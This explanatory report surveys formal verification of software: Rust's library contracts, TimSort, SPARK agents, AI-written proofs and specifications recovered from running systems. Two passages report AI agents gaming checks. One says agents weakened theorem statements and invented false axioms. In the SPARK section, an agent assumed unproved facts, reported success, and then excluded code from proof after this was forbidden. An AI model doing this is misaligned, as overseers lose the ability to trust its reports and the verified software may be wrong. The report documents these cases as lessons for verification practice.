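`Ok(i)` gives the position of a match. `Err(i)` means that x is absent, and i is the position where a program could insert it without breaking the order. For the slice 2, 4, 4, 7, these are the permitted results:

| Value | Permitted results |
|---|---|
| 7 | Ok(3) |
| 4 | Ok(1) or Ok(2) |
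| 5 | Err(3) |
| 9 | Err(4) |

When a value occurs more than once, the function may return any of its positions, and according to Rust's documentation, the choice may change in later versions. A program that relies on getting the first match could pass all its tests today and fail after an update. An attempt to prove the program correct would fail immediately, because the contract doesn't guarantee the first match.

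A program that inserts 5 at position 3 keeps the slice sorted. The proof needs only the `Err` clause, so it stays valid if the library's maintainers switch to a faster search algorithm.

### Safety and results

The Rust compiler rejects most code that could cause memory errors. Code marked `unsafe` can do things the compiler cannot check, such as following a raw pointer, so programmers must avoid undefined behaviour themselves. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) counts about 7,500 unsafe functions in the library and 3,000 safe functions that use unsafe code internally.

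A function contract can therefore specify only that a function is safe, or also what its result must be. `binary_search` must not cause undefined behaviour even if the slice is unsorted. A version that always returned `Err(0)` would meet this safety requirement, but not the function contract above.

Another example is `replace(dest, src)`, which stores `src` in `dest` and returns the old value. *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort*, the handbook of a project to verify the library, shows a faulty version that returns the new value instead. The caller and `dest` then both own the same value, and if each frees its memory, the program has undefined behaviour. The verifier VeriFast rejects this version using a specification derived from the function's type. But that specification requires only that the caller and `dest` own separate values, so a version that left `dest` unchanged and returned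 `src` would satisfy it. A full specification also requires that the result equal the old value of `dest` and that the new value of `dest` equal `src`. Either condition alone would rule out the version that leaves `dest` unchanged.

Specifying a function's intended results can expose bugs that weaker checks miss. *Kani* (Zech 2026) describes case studies on industrial Rust projects that had previously proved only the absence of panics (controlled crashes). Function contracts extended these proofs to functional correctness and exposed six previously unknown bugs.

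The standard library project nevertheless focuses on safety. Le Blanc and Lam (2025) explain in *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* that Rust has an exhaustive list of the sources of undefined behaviour, but people do not agree on how much functional correctness a specification should cover. In Dodds's terms, people broadly agree on the safety specification but not on the full specification.

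### Challenges with cash rewards

Amazon Web Services proposed the verification project, and the Rust Foundation, a nonprofit, has hosted it as a public contest since November 2024. Each challenge specifies the functions to verify, the permitted assumptions and the success criteria. There is usually a reward, which ranged from $5,000 to $25,000 in October 2025. A committee made up mostly of Amazon staff reviews the solutions.

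A solution must run automatically, use an approved tool and leave the library's runtime behaviour unchanged. Two committee members have to approve it. Reviewers also check that the function contracts include the safety conditions in the documentation, since a proof could otherwise succeed against the wrong conditions. Accepted proofs go into a copy of the library, and all of them run again whenever someone proposes a change to that copy.

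Most solutions use Kani, whose users write proof harnesses. A harness resembles a unit test but calls the function with symbolic values that stand for every possible input. Kani unrolls loops up to a set limit and reports a failure if a loop could run longer, unless someone supplies a loop invariant.

VeriFast can handle data structures of any size, but its proofs take more work. Bart Jacobs of KU Leuven used it to solve a challenge on linked lists, in which each element points to its neighbours. The challenge required proofs for lists of any length. According to Cook and colleagues, the proof covers 19 functions directly and five more that call them. Some of its function contracts also specify what the function must produce. For example, after the function that adds a node to the front runs, the list must contain the new node followed by the old ones. Jacobs had to modify the code slightly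 for VeriFast, so another tool checks that the modified version allows every behaviour of the original.

The project has approved two other tools, ESBMC and Flux. By October 2025, contributors had solved nine of the 27 challenges, six with Kani, two with VeriFast and one by random testing. By March 2026 there were 29 challenges. A newer count of solutions is hard to find, although the RustConf (2026) programme listed an announcement of new winners for September.

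### What the 11,970 verified functions have in common

Contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand in the project's first 16 months, but growth in handwritten function contracts levelled off around October 2025. Amazon's developers responded with Autoharness, a tool that generates a harness for any function whose inputs Kani can represent. It produced 16,748 harnesses, and 11,970 of them passed:

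| Functions verified with Autoharness | With a function contract | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 184 | 622 |
| Safe, with unsafe code inside | 44 | 926 |
| Other safe functions | 67 | 10,127 |

Passing means Kani found none of the errors it checks for, such as reading outside an array or using uninitialized memory. Kani doesn't check for data races or violations of Rust's rules about several pointers to the same data. The 622 unsafe functions without a function contract passed on every input, which may mean only that Kani can't detect the kind of danger they pose. Cook and colleagues treat them as candidates for human review. Counting those checked with handwritten harnesses, 989 functions have passed against a function contract.

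Autoharness skipped 17,207 functions. More than half are generic, meaning they work with many types of data, and the tool cannot yet create inputs for an unspecified type. The two challenges on concurrent code were also unsolved.

By March 2026, the project had found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, but it had exposed incorrect documentation and wrong results from some processor-specific functions. *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (Rust Foundation, 2026) takes this as an endorsement of the library's existing tests. That reading looked too optimistic by November, when *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reported several memory-safety bugs that Microsoft researchers had found with an AI-based scanner. Some of these bugs allowed a program written entirely in safe Rust to trigger undefined behaviour.

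One recurring cause of the bugs was library code that relied on the caller's code being correct. For example, a caller may define an inconsistent way to compare two elements. Library functions usually receive such code through generic parameters, so Autoharness would have skipped many of the functions at risk. The bugs therefore don't necessarily contradict the proofs, but they show how much a count of verified functions can leave out.

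### TimSort: a failed proof exposes a bug

*OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) describes an attempt to prove the correctness of TimSort, Java's library sort, using KeY, a verification tool for Java. The attempt exposed a bug. Android and Python also used the algorithm, and de Gouw and de Boer estimated that it ran on billions of computers, phones and cloud services.

TimSort divides its input into already sorted runs, keeps their lengths on a stack and merges neighbouring runs. Each length is supposed to exceed the one above it on the stack, and also the sum of the two above it. If they do, the lengths grow so quickly towards the bottom that even a huge input needs only a short stack, so Java reserved an array of limited size for it.

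After adding a run, the program checked this rule only near the top of the stack. Small numbers show how that can fail:

| Step | Stack, newest run last |
|---|---|
| Before | 14, 10, 3, 2 |
| Add a run of length 4 | 14, 10, 3, 2, 4 |
| Merge 3 and 2, because 3 is less than 2 + 4 | 14, 10, 5, 4 |

The program now checks that 10 is greater than 5 + 4 and that 5 is greater than 4, then stops checking. But 14 is less than 10 + 5, so the rule no longer holds further down the stack. If this happens often enough, the stack outgrows its array and the program crashes.

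The proof needed the rule as an invariant, but the rule could not be proved because it was false. Ordinary tests were unlikely to expose the bug because the crash requires a large input arranged in a particular way. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute where de Gouw worked, an earlier attempt to fix the error had failed.

The researchers corrected the check and proved with KeY that this removed the bug. That proof doesn't establish that the output is a sorted permutation of the input. Python adopted the corrected check. Java's developers kept the old check and enlarged the array, and later analysis found another error in that fix.

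### Libraries that come with function contracts

Verus is the Rust verifier used for CryptoProver's proofs. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) reports that Amazon uses it for critical code, including parts of the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates customers' virtual machines. Verus has its own library, vstd, which contains proved facts about mathematical sequences, sets and maps, as well as function contracts for ordinary Rust functions. For example, one contract states that appending a value to a list gives the old list followed by that value. Verus assumes these contracts are correct and does not check them against the Rust code.

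Dafny's standard libraries are mostly written in Dafny, so its verifier can check them. For operations such as reading a file, they rely on outside code whose behaviour is assumed rather than proved. Lean's library states properties of its functions as separate theorems, including two showing that its merge sort returns a sorted list and that this list is a permutation of the input. But compiled Lean programs also depend on the C++ runtime, where fuzzing lean-zip exposed a memory error.

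Every assumed function contract is part of the trusted base. Suppose a contract for `binary_search` wrongly states that the function returns the position of the first match. A program could then use that position as the number of smaller elements, and the proof would succeed. But if the program searches for 4 in `[2, 4, 4, 7]`, the correct answer is 1 and the real function may return 2.

*Surveying the Rust Verification Landscape* (2024) takes up this problem for intrinsics, operations that the compiler itself provides. It reports no known technique for verifying how a compiler implements them, so it proposes writing function contracts that the Rust community agrees on. Tests can add evidence that a specification matches the implementation. Cryspen's *Formally Specifying and Testing the Rust Standard Library* describes executable specifications of 565 intrinsics that process several numbers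 at once. Random tests comparing these specifications with the real operations exposed bugs in Rust's code for two of them.

Proving a library function correct would turn its assumed contract into a proved one. However, the tools use different notations. Kani accepts ordinary true-or-false expressions, while VeriFast also needs statements about which code owns which memory. The Rust language team has accepted function contracts as an experimental feature, but Cook and colleagues expect each tool to need its own additions.

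### AI proofs and specifications for library code

The largest AI result so far concerns security properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved such properties for the compiled code of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, based on the total in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Like code that meets Rust's safety requirements, a library with these properties can still return wrong answers.

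Agents can also prove the theory on which library proofs depend. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) presents Aria, which combines a coding agent with a program that checks its work. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in four core modules of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs. It also proved 217 lemmas from RustBelt, which defines what Rust's types mean and is the basis for the specifications that VeriFast generates. No Rocq expert intervened. However, people had already stated the lemmas, and their proofs are public and may have been in the model's training data.

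AI-written specifications are less reliable. *KaPilot* (2026) tests a group of agents on writing Kani specifications for 124 Rust functions. The agents succeeded on 88.9% of the functions that had a reference specification and 71.4% of the others. Only 57.4% of the specifications that could be compared with a reference were equivalent to it or better, so passing Kani's check is weak evidence that a specification is complete.

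Cook and colleagues also had a language model translate the safety comments in Rust's code into function contracts. They have not measured the model's accuracy, and a person must review each contract before it enters the library. Omitting a necessary precondition may make the proof fail, but adding an unnecessary one can hide a bug, as it can in rules for the Certora Prover.

### From library functions to whole programs

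A program can call only verified functions and still be wrong. Suppose an online shop's code uses `binary_search` to find a product's price but doesn't add tax. The customer pays too little, even though the search returns the right position. The standard library's function contracts don't cover tax, so the shop needs its own specification.

Library function contracts still make the shop's program easier to verify. The verifier can use the few lines of `binary_search`'s contract without analyzing the function's loop or needing an invariant for it. If 1,000 programs call the function, they can all reuse the same proof that it meets its contract. The verifier must still check that each program meets the function's preconditions, so it would reject a shop program that searched an unsorted list.

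The program's own code may still need a long proof. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) collects proof tasks from real Rust systems because it was unclear whether language models could write such proofs from scratch. Earlier tests had mostly used small programs, or asked a model to complete one proof when experts had supplied the rest.

How much work a library saves also depends on what its function contracts cover. If the contract for `binary_search` guaranteed only that it causes no undefined behaviour, that would not be enough to prove that the shop's price belongs to the right product. The Rust project's function contracts mainly concern safety, so they currently help much more with later proofs of memory safety than with proofs of correct results.

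## What these domains share and how far the approach carries to other software

The ten cases differ in who decided what counts as correct and in how much a pass establishes.

| Case | Who wrote the specification | What it covers | Who supplies the proof | What else must be right | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compilers | Researchers, following the C standard | Compiled code behaves as its source allows | Researchers, later AI agents | Semantics of C and assembly, unverified parser and linker | That the source program is right |
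| Assembly routines | Library developers, from processor manuals | Result equals an arithmetic expression | Developers | Processor model | Constant time and memory safety, which need separate proofs |
| Cryptographic primitives | Standards bodies, with developers transcribing | Output equals the standard's | Developers or AI agents | Transcription, translators, compiler | Constant time, correct use of the primitive |
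| Generated field arithmetic | Researchers, from ordinary arithmetic | Result is right modulo a prime | The generator's developers, once | The chosen prime, the C compiler | Correct curve formulas built on top |
| Constant-time code | Researchers | Leaks do not depend on secrets | Automatic checkers or developers | Leakage model, list of public inputs | Correct results |
| Parsers and serializers | Researchers, partly from format standards | Round trip, often one encoding per value | Generator developers or AI agents | Format description, language runtime | Conformance to the standard, if only the round trip was proved |
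| Ethereum tokens | The standard's authors, with auditors adding rules | Transfers and total supply | Automatic provers or AI agents | EVM model, the prover's settings | Sensible economics |
| Move contracts | Framework developers or AI agents | Results, changed storage, aborts | SMT solver, with hints | Prover, virtual machine | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Access policies | AWS for the language, each organization for the target | Which requests a policy allows | SMT solver | Schema, target, policy engine | That the target matches what the organization wants |
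| Rust standard library | Contributors, from the documentation | Mostly memory safety | Contributors, with automatic tools | Each tool's model of Rust | Correct results, in most cases |

Seven of the ten specifications start from something that existed before anyone planned to verify code against it: the C standard, processor manuals, cipher standards, modular arithmetic, format standards, ERC-20 and Rust's documentation. Most of these texts exist because people who do not work together needed their programs to be compatible, a need that does not arise for a company's internal billing program.

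The need for programs to agree is not enough by itself, since PDF has a standard too. The difference seems to be what happens to a program that deviates from the standard. A cipher implementation with one wrong bit fails on its first message, whereas users like a PDF reader that tolerates faulty files.

### The five marks, tested on the ten cases

Dodds's rule of thumb is that a useful specification is mathematically clean, easy to reason about, encapsulated, broadly agreed upon and stable. Field arithmetic and ciphers have all five properties, but most of the other cases lack at least one.

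Instruction sets are messy, but they work as specifications because a proof about a routine uses only the definitions of the instructions in that routine. The constant-time definition is clean, but its leakage model is not stable. People disagree about details of C and about how much of each Rust library function's result to specify. In both cases, someone picked a version and graded code against it.

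The specification of the Cedar language has all five marks, but an organization's own access rules often have few of them. This is why some of AutoCedar's verified policies enforced the wrong target.

Token contracts lack a specification of their economic behaviour. Suppose Alice and Bob own all 150 tokens of a contract, and its issuer then creates 1,000,000 tokens for himself. The sum of the balances and the total supply both rise to 1,000,150, so the supply rule holds. The transfer rule holds too, because nobody transferred anything. But Alice and Bob's share has fallen from 100% to 0.015%. ERC-20 does not specify who may create tokens, and some tokens are designed to allow unlimited creation, so no rule for all tokens can forbid it.

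The marks therefore describe individual specifications better than whole kinds of software. A grader can check the part of a program that has a clean, agreed specification but has to leave the rest to other methods. The ten cases can't show that the marks are necessary, because they all come from domains where someone had already succeeded.

### Four kinds of reuse

The same word, reuse, covers four arrangements that give a grader different amounts of help.

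- A language or machine semantics, such as CompCert's C or the EVM definition, applies to every program in the language. It defines what a program does but not what it is for, so the grader needs a target from elsewhere, such as an older version of the program.
- A published algorithm, such as ChaCha20, fixes the complete output for every input. It grades any number of implementations, but only of that algorithm.
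- A generic property, such as constant-time execution, the round trip or memory safety, applies to programs with quite different purposes. It is cheap to reuse and weak, since a program can satisfy it and compute the wrong thing.
- An interface rule, such as the supply rule for tokens or the function contract of `binary_search`, grades every program that offers the same functions. It covers whatever all of those programs have in common.

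Most serious grading combines these kinds of specification. A grader for ChaCha20 in Arm assembly needs the Arm semantics to define what the instructions do, the RFC to define the correct result, and the constant-time property to rule out timing leaks. The program that calls the cipher must also follow an interface rule that forbids using a nonce twice with the same key.

A formal specification written for one verification tool often can't be reused in another. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* counts dozens of incompatible formalizations of C semantics, along with competing models of memory and concurrency. A theorem proved about a program under one of these definitions doesn't carry over to a tool built on another unless someone proves that the two agree. The essay proposes a single extensible semantics for each major language. Until such semantics exist, a grader who chooses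 a specification also has to choose the tool, which excludes submitters whose proofs use a different one.

### Why a fixed target suits AI-written code

When the specification exists before the code, the submitter cannot adjust it. This matters because agents that could change the theorem statement have repeatedly done so. They removed a step bound from a compiler theorem, reduced statements to True and invented false axioms. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, worked under a fixed preservation theorem and had to find optimizations it could prove correct.

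A specification that someone else wrote in advance is also less likely to contain the same misreading of a standard as the code, so the proof is more likely to fail where the code is wrong.

When many submissions share one specification, a grader can also compare the programs that pass. Two verified multiplication routines return the same results, so the faster one is better. If the programs have only passed a test suite, the faster one may be faster because it skips a rare case.

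A specification still must not be so strict that it blocks valid programs or so loose that it admits wrong ones. Federico Mora of the University of Waterloo makes this point about programming interfaces in *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues), the report of an expert seminar held in September 2025.

These advantages may give a misleading impression of what AI can do. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* argues that benchmarks shape what the leading AI companies optimize for. Domains with fixed specifications are the easiest to turn into benchmarks and training tasks, so models may improve faster there than on software with vague requirements.

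### SPARK: 49,280 proof obligations

A project at the German security company secunet tested how far agents can get when the software extends beyond these domains. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents wrote about 75,900 lines of security software in Ada and SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proof. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, turns each possible run-time error and each function contract into proof obligations for SMT solvers.

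The software includes cryptography, the protocols TLS 1.3 (for web connections), IKEv2 (for virtual private networks) and SSH (for remote logins), a certificate authority, and a client for the messaging system Matrix. GPT-5.5 did the first part of the work and Claude Opus 4.8 the rest. The supervisor gave strategic hints and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps. GNATprove discharged all 49,280 obligations. What they establish varies a great deal:

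| Software | What GNATprove established | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2, SHA-3, AES, X25519 | Correct results | Official test vectors |
| Parsing of X.509 certificates | Parsed fields follow the format's grammar | Unit tests, use in TLS |
| Five families of post-quantum schemes, including ML-KEM and FrodoKEM | No run-time errors | Official test vectors |
| IKEv2, TLS 1.3 and Matrix, SSH | No run-time errors | Connections to independent programs |
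| A hash map that a person wrote | Correct results | Unit tests |

"No run-time errors" means no overflow, no access outside an array and no reading of uninitialized data.

The agents thus proved functional correctness only for familiar kinds of code, namely primitives, parsers and a data structure. Nobody had a formal specification of the protocols to prove the code against. ML-KEM does have an exact standard, but Philipp explains that the agents proved full correctness only for primitives whose mathematics was simple enough to model. The obstacle for ML-KEM was therefore the effort of modelling and proving.

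Only the hash map comes close to formal grading as defined here, because a person had written both the code and its contracts, and the agent had to supply the proof. In every other case, the agent also wrote the specification.

### The faults that the prover missed

The clearest fault was in the SSH code. SSH derives each session key by hashing four values in a fixed order:

hash(K, H, X, session id).

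The agent's code derived each key by hashing the shared secret K, a letter X that distinguishes the keys, a hash H of the key exchange, and the session id, in that order. X and H were swapped. Every proof obligation succeeded, because none specified the order. The handshake also succeeded, since it depends only on H. Then the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. A test against a second copy of the agent's own code would have passed, because both copies would have derived the same wrong keys.

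In FrodoKEM, a post-quantum encryption scheme, the agent's encoder packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest of the scheme's parameter sets. The proofs succeeded anyway. The code also passed the test vectors for the smallest set, but the vectors for the larger sets exposed the error.

Human review caught a third problem, which was that when the agent could not prove some obligations about ML-KEM, it used a command that makes the prover assume a fact, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this in the agent's instructions, the agent excluded code from proof altogether in many places. Banning such exclusions automatically was impractical because some parts, such as network access, legitimately need them, so the project still relies on a person to notice misuse.

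The provers also could not check timing. Philipp turned constant-time execution into a pass-or-fail test with TIMECOP and dudect, a statistical tool that can find leaks but cannot prove there are none.

ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took only about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in API fees. For FrodoKEM, the supervisor spent about six hours, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to produce a comparable program and proof. That is a 40-fold reduction in working time, which Philipp lowers to 20-fold to allow for review and for preparing the agent's instructions. This is a single comparison, and both proofs covered only run-time errors.

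Philipp mainly proposes that standards bodies publish machine-readable formal specifications alongside their prose and test vectors. With such specifications, a proof could have caught both the FrodoKEM encoder error and the swapped SSH values. He also suggests having several agents implement the same standard independently and comparing the results, which used to cost too much.

### Dodds's niche and the web browser

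In his essay for Galois, Dodds calls naturally specifiable systems "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche". The web browser is one of his examples of software outside this niche. If someone demanded a verified browser, nobody could say what to prove. Chrome has no formal specification, and Dodds doubts that anyone could write a precise and coherent one. A browser's real top-level specification may be its user stories, short descriptions of what people want to do with it, and these are very hard to express formally.

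He says large systems tend to have too many partial specifications, including slide decks, manuals, tests and the team's habits, and that these contradict one another. One client might offer him a two-slide presentation and another a 7,000-page requirements document. When his team found that a system violated such a document, the client might reply that the violation didn't matter, or that the requirement had changed six months earlier.

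Some parts of a browser have specifications. The major browsers already use verified field arithmetic, and WebAssembly, which they run, has a mechanized semantics. Graders can check those parts one at a time. The rest includes everything the user sees. Philipp met the same limit with the Matrix client, whose windows and input forms are also written in SPARK. GNATprove could show that the interface code has no run-time errors, but no proof obligation covers whether an interface is smooth or looks acceptable.

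Some work on a whole browser could also be graded without defining a correct browser. Willison (2026) describes how Puter compiled Firefox to WebAssembly, so that it runs inside another browser, using Claude tokens worth an estimated $25,000. Such a port should naturally behave like the original, which is a refinement statement of the kind proved for CompCert. Nobody has proved it for this port, and C++ and Rust, the main languages of Firefox, lack a complete semantics. The obstacle is that missing semantics, which Dodds would call expensive, rather than the lack of a definition of a correct browser.

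### Kleppmann's prediction

Kleppmann argues that, for most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. If AI makes proofs cheap, this comparison changes. He expects formal verification to become mainstream, and developers would then read AI-written code as rarely as they now read compiler-generated machine code. He thinks the lasting obstacle may be engineering culture.

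In the lecture abstract *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?*, Dodds (2026) shares the premise, suggesting that AI may soon be better at mathematics than any human expert. Dodds and Kleppmann disagree about how much work will remain once proofs take little effort. Suppose a project once needed 200 hours for the proof and 20 for the specification. If AI cuts the proof to 10 hours, the specification grows from 9% of the work to 67%. Kleppmann would point out that the total has fallen from 220 hours to 30. Dodds would answer that most systems could never realistically have been specified in 20 hours.

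The evidence on proofs supports Kleppmann. Agents have ported CompCert, verified cryptographic libraries and proved contracts as large as those people deploy. He is probably also right that writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand, but that comparison matters less once agents write the proofs.

The evidence on specifications is worse for him. He expects AI to help translate between natural and formal language, and regards the loss of subtle meaning as a manageable risk. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best model did far worse on specifications than on programs. *Specification Engineering* also includes a study by Mauricio Castillo-Effen of people and AI agents designing search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents that looked like specifications but did not work as specifications, often because the agents had settled details too early or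 let the meanings of terms change.

*LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter essay, looks at TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time. It reports that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude", which suggests that many people wanted to write specifications but lacked the skill. When beginners let AI write them, though, the results are poor. The same writer had argued a year earlier that these tools greatly help experts. Kleppmann likewise concedes that reading and writing specifications still takes expertise.

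A specification may help designers think and still be useless for grading. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* explains that a design specification can be short because it leaves out most of what the program does. Someone has to put much of that detail back to generate code from the specification or prove that code refines it, and the essay considers this too much work for most projects. Easier refinement proofs would reduce part of that work, but someone would still have to decide what the omitted details should be.

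### Specifications recovered from running systems

If nobody wrote a specification, someone may be able to recover one from the system itself. A recorder logs each action the system takes. Each record, called a window, contains the action and the states before and after it. A candidate specification passes a window if it gives the same end state for the same starting state and action. *SysMoBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written specifications of real systems, uses recordings this way.

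In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) asked four Claude models to specify a spinlock from the operating system Asterinas. A spinlock lets one thread at a time use a resource while others keep retrying. All four specifications had valid syntax, passed a search of their reachable states and satisfied rules such as "no two threads hold the lock". Yet Claude Haiku 4.5's specification could never leave its initial state, so it satisfied that rule trivially, because no thread could ever take the lock.

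Replaying 28 recorded windows exposed the problem. Six of them leave the state unchanged, so a specification that does nothing passes 21.4% of the 28, which was Haiku's score. Opus 4.8 scored 89.3%. Fable 5 scored only 50%, largely for a technical reason. Its specification stored each thread's status in a private variable that the replay did not set, so it ignored every release of the lock. When the models instead wrote one plain function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, all four scored 100%.

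The method did less well on a larger system, the database Etcd, which uses the Raft protocol to keep copies of data on several servers in agreement. None of 20 first attempts to specify Etcd's version of Raft passed every check, although a handwritten specification matched all 97 windows. SysMoBench had earlier reported that a model reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper instead of describing Etcd's code.

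The version in the paper might even be the better target for a grader, because a specification that matches every recording also reproduces every bug in the recordings. Like EquiVM's specifications, it can show that a rewritten program behaves like the old one, but not that either program is correct.

### A restaurant's payment system

A recovered description becomes more useful when someone adds a requirement. In Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, the system is the payment software of the author's own restaurant, which Claude models had written. It has to keep the register, the card terminal and the payment company in agreement, although the register and terminal cannot communicate directly. Claude agents built a TLA+ model from the source code and checked it against rules such as this one:

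No reachable state has a successful charge, a cancelled or declined order, no recorded payment and no note that would allow later recovery.

The main paths satisfied the rules, but the audit found seven gaps in the handling of failures. In the most serious, a staff member cancels an order while the register's charge request is still in transit, so there is no charge to cancel yet. The charge then appears on the terminal, the customer taps a card, and the customer is charged for an order that the register shows as cancelled. In another, the software accepted payments of $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked the orders as paid.

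This system is unlike a compiler or a cipher, and nobody had specified it in advance, but its core was still small. Depending on the failures allowed, the original model had only 43 to 103 distinct states, and a checker examined them all in under a second. When Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 wrote plain functions from the source code, the functions matched all 101 recorded windows in each of five attempts. The code already had a clear boundary between one step and the next, which probably made both tasks easier than they were for Raft.

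The recordings came from an emulator of the payment company's service. When the register repeats a request, the company's service returns an error that includes the number of the existing charge. The code looked for this number in the wrong field, and the emulator, which had the same origins as the code, put it in the same wrong field, so no recording could reveal the mistake. A single request to the company's own test service revealed it. OpenSSH likewise revealed the swapped SSH values.

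Some requirements were in neither the code nor the recordings. A first version of the repair issued refunds automatically. The owner rejected this because the register cannot distinguish employees who may give refunds from those who may not, so every employee would have been able to give them. Dubray notes that the formal method could not have found this constraint.

The study is limited because one person designed the programming pattern, owned the system and ran the audit, with Claude models on both sides. But the payment errors are concrete, and they weaken the pessimistic reading of Dodds's view. He grants that most systems obey some formal specification for some core functionality, though behavior outside that core is less clear-cut. The restaurant's software fits that description, and checking its core was worthwhile.

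### How much code has a usable specification?

No published measurement of this share seems to exist. Measuring it would require a definition of "specification", and the experts at the 2025 seminar could not agree on one. Some meant a statement of expected behaviour, such as a function contract, while others included almost any software document, even the code. According to Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications*, the most common specifications in practice are individual test cases.

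The Rust standard library gives a rough idea of how much work remains. By March 2026, 989 of its functions had passed a check against a function contract. That is about 3% of the roughly 34,000 functions that Autoharness considered, including those it skipped. The figure measures work done so far, not what is possible, but few bodies of code are better documented or more widely reused.

Smart contracts, too, mostly lack specifications. At the seminar, Yi Li described recovering them either by inferring rules from a contract's past transactions or by reusing rules from similar contracts. The first method can produce a false requirement from what users merely happened to do. If no user has ever transferred tokens to himself, the history contains no evidence of whether such a transfer should leave the balance unchanged. Michael Whalen of Amazon Web Services called it a grand challenge to specify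 the properties that matter to customers when many separate services have to cooperate to provide them.

The Communications of the ACM article *It's the Specification, Stupid!* argues for a deliberate effort to specify more software. It estimates that a coordinated project could produce eight to ten large, compatible specifications in 100 to 120 person-years, or 10 to 15 person-years each. They would cover components such as instruction sets, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and databases. The estimate is based on its authors' experience with large verification projects, and AI might reduce the effort needed. Much other software depends on these components, so each specification would serve many programs, but an online shop, for example, would still need its own specification of how to add tax.
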